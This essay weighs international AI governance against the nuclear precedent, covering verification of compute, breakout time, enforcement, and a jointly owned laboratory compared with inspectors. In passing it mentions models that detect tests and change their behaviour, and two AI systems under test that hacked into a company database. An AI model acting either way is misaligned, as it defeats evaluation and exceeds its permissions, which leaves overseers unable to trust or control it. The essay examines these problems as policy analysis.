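Published training methods, like the centrifuge designs that Khan took from the Netherlands, cannot be taken back. Whoever got those designs still had to obtain uranium and build a plant, which took years, but someone who reads about a better training method may already own the chips to use it on, and the method lets each chip do more. MIRI's drafts would therefore restrict research as well as training.

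### How close lawful work is to the forbidden kind

A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, or in a month using only 1 per cent of its capacity while the rest did ordinary work. The operator wouldn't need to move any chips, so inspectors couldn't detect this by counting them. They would have to check what the chips were doing.

Enrichment plants have the same weakness in a milder form, since a plant that fuels one large reactor could turn its product into a bomb's worth of uranium in about five days. Breakout time is the time between a decision to break out and a finished weapon, and Brundage notes that the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at about a year. He thinks that for AI it could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important change, though he says the most dangerous work might take months and that nobody knows.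 The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month, which would be too slow for the shorter times.

Inspectors would also struggle to establish what a trained model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six kinds of oversight, rates the IAEA's accountability as strong because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. A test of an AI system can show that it has a dangerous ability but can never show that it lacks one. Some recent models can also detect a test and change their behaviour, so inspectors may have to outwit the system they are testing, a problem that nuclear material doesn't pose.

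Rost's point applies to rules about abilities, such as a ban on models that can design a pathogen, but much less to rules about compute, which inspectors can measure. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, though, and better algorithms make it rougher. An agency that relied on compute alone would therefore learn less each year about what models can do, even if its measurements were accurate.

### Who holds the technology

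In 1946 the United States government owned every plant that could make bomb material, so it could offer to hand them over. But private companies own most of today's AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The United States has received 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, and China about 10 per cent.

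Brundage thinks it is very feasible for inspectors to track the ten largest data centres, each of which costs billions, but much harder to track the top hundred and harder still the top thousand. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from other companies, so inspectors could also compare the chip owners' records with the developers' own. Inspectors would have to look beyond the best-known laboratories, however, because the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half the world's total at the end of 2025, and the remaining compute could also be used to train models.

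The same facts are an obstacle to international ownership. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The consultants of 1946 did not settle how to compensate countries for their uranium ore, and an AI authority would have to compensate shareholders with far more money than any international body has paid.

### Who would act on a violation

None of the countries that the IAEA's Board referred to the Security Council over secret nuclear work had a veto there, but the United States and China, which hold most AI chips, both do. If either were reported to the council for breaking an AI agreement, it could veto any response.

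Similarly, inspection rights stronger than the IAEA's did not help with chemical weapons when a permanent member of the UN Security Council was involved. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) compares the IAEA with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors can arrive at twelve hours' notice. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia's support for Syria prevented stronger action in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

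Chip suppliers could punish a violator by cutting off its supply, without going through the Security Council, as they would under Belfield's chip agreement. But American and Chinese buyers account for about 82 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022. To punish an American violation, Washington would have to cut off its own companies, and China makes some of its own chips.

### The case for an international owner

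The best argument for ownership is that there may be little time to respond to a violation. The IAEA's Board needed months to refer Iran to the Security Council. If a forbidden training run takes seven hours, any procedure that starts with an inspector's report is too slow. If the agency were the owner, its staff would be at the controls and could decline to start the run.

Weak enforcement is another reason to favor international ownership. If only one laboratory were allowed to train the most capable systems, governments would not have to establish why another was doing so, and they would have less to argue about before they acted. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues have explicitly revived the consultants' idea of international control, while admitting that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty. According to Wasil, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also supported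 having a joint international laboratory in the final few years before AGI.

But ownership would not remove the need to search. Wasil points out that a joint laboratory would require a large effort to detect unauthorised projects elsewhere, so someone would still have to find the thousand missing chips. The owner has an advantage only at the sites it runs, which are also the easiest for an inspectorate to watch.

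The owner's models could also be stolen or seized. The 1946 remedy of distributing plants among several countries works badly for AI, because each copy of a model's weights is complete. If the laboratory had sites in five countries, thieves could steal everything from any one of them, but if it had only one site, the host country could seize it all. Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project of the 1940s, even though it was among the most closely guarded projects in history. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under such security.

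Such a body would also have great power. The 1946 authority would have controlled bomb material and much of the world's nuclear electricity. A monopoly on the most capable AI could extend to scientific research, business, policing and war. Rost tests institutions partly by whether the people they affect can challenge their decisions, and he judges that the AI companies' voluntary commitments fail. A single laboratory with no competitor would need a very good way for people to challenge its decisions, and the usual proposals include little about who would provide one.

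Accidents raise a similar problem. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that in the summer of 2026 two AI systems under test hacked into a company's database, which their developers had not intended. Plutonium cannot act on its own, so the nuclear planners only had to guard against governments and thieves. An international AI laboratory could have the same kind of accident, and without an outside inspector it would judge its own safety.

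The leading states and companies would have to agree to all this, and at present they would refuse. The White House has rejected central control of AI by international bodies. China has reason to distrust any American design, since the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. A joint laboratory built from American companies' chips and staff would look very much as if it did.

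### The case for inspectors, and what Iran suggests about them

Inspection requires countries to give up much less than ownership does, since they keep their companies, which keep their own chips and products. It also relies on interests that rivals share. Brundage argues that hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or to make biological weapons easier to build, so governments might agree on minimum standards and audit everyone with a great deal of computing power. Each side could then take the precautions without fearing that the other had skipped them.

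The technical prospects for verifying an AI treaty are better than critics of an "IAEA for AI" often acknowledge. Hatz describes a study of nuclear arms control in which Mauricio Baker concluded that the task might be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided that inspectors concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips, and governments develop the methods beforehand. The arithmetic above supports his conclusion for large, declared sites, but offers little support for small clusters and none for copied weights.

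Wasil and Brundage both think international inspection is useful, but both use Iran to argue that it is not enough. Brundage, writing during an attack on Iran, observed that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings and yet "bombs are still falling". The remaining dispute was over what he calls the last mile. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. His AI equivalent is whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its effort to automate AI research, which counting chips would not reveal.

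He suggests that AI systems might do some of the auditing, which could help because a human team cannot follow a change that takes minutes. But the agency would then depend on systems whose behaviour it could not fully verify. Rost warns that disclosure loses its value as a remedy once AI systems are part of the process meant to govern them.

Wasil thinks the 2015 agreement shows how vulnerable such deals are to a change of leadership in one major power, and he expects compliance with any AI agreement to fluctuate in the same way. But he doesn't think an AI agreement has to be permanent, as a ban on nuclear weapons is meant to be. It might only need to hold until researchers know how to build advanced systems safely, which he suggests could take 10, 30 or 50 years. On that view, an agreement that broke down after a decade could still have served its purpose if the research had succeeded by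 then, though that success is not guaranteed.

Iran is weaker evidence against inspection than it first appears. Brundage himself thinks the war might not have happened if the 2015 agreement, which relied on inspectors, had survived. An international owner of Natanz would have faced the same change in U.S. policy.

### Starting weak

The IAEA's founders accepted weak powers and expected to add to them. Those powers did grow, but it took forty years. The last step, the Additional Protocol of 1997, came six years after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Belfield's plan for an AI agency relies on the same kind of growth.

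The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that continued for six years, sales would grow about 250-fold. Epoch AI expects companies to run into economic limits within a few years unless AI itself speeds up growth, so the trend may not last. Even so, an agency that strengthened its rules only after a scandal, and took six years to do it as the IAEA did, would probably be regulating hardware and methods that the industry no longer used.

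The nuclear powers could also wait for the agency to get stronger, because during its weak years only a few countries had plants that could make bomb material, and new plants took a long time to build. Even so, several countries got the bomb or came close in that period.

A better argument for starting early concerns records. No outside body recorded the superpowers' first years of plutonium production, and that plutonium is still usable today. Chips, by contrast, wear out after some years, and new ones soon outnumber old. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that exist when a register opens will make up 38 per cent of the total after one year, 15 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. A register could therefore cover most of the world's computing power within two years of opening, even without tracing any older chips.

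The older chips would still matter in the meantime, because 200,000 missing chips would remain usable until they failed, and better algorithms would make each of them more useful. But unlike the nuclear problem, this one eventually shrinks. So an agency that could at first only record every new advanced chip and its owner would be worth more than one that began by publishing standards, because standards can be written later but missing records are hard to reconstruct. The Finnish and Norwegian call and the Paris Call both begin with standards or tests.

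### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some critics, whose objections Hatz collects, think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is a mistake from the start. They argue that a nuclear weapon is a narrow kind of military device, while AI is a general technology used throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and software is hard to detect. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the danger of nuclear weapons was not in dispute after Hiroshima.

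These objections vary in strength. Nuclear technology also had civilian uses, and the overlap between power and weapons was the central problem for the consultants of 1946, so AI differs in degree, though the difference is large. The objection about Hiroshima is weaker than it seems. Agreement about the danger was not enough to create a nuclear agency, though an AI agency may still need it. Governments in 1946 agreed that the bomb was terrible but not on what to do about it, and the IAEA came eleven years later, partly for reasons other than fear.

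The objection about software is the most damaging because safeguards depend on counting nuclear material, and model weights can't be counted that way. A proposal that copies the IAEA's board, budget and inspectors without specifying what the inspectors would measure copies only the least important part of the agency.

Hatz replies that most scholars use the nuclear comparison as a source of vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, warnings about what has failed, and examples that make bold proposals respectable, rather than as a template. She argues that differences between the two technologies can also be instructive, because it is useful to learn that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for chips.

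This is a good defence of studying the nuclear record, which the five questions depend on because they ask where AI differs. It is a weaker defence of the proposals. Statesmen once took international ownership seriously, which shows that such an idea can get a hearing but not that it would work. As Zaidi and Dafoe caution, there is also only one nuclear history to learn from, so we cannot test whether a different Soviet leader or a better draft would have changed the outcome in 1946.
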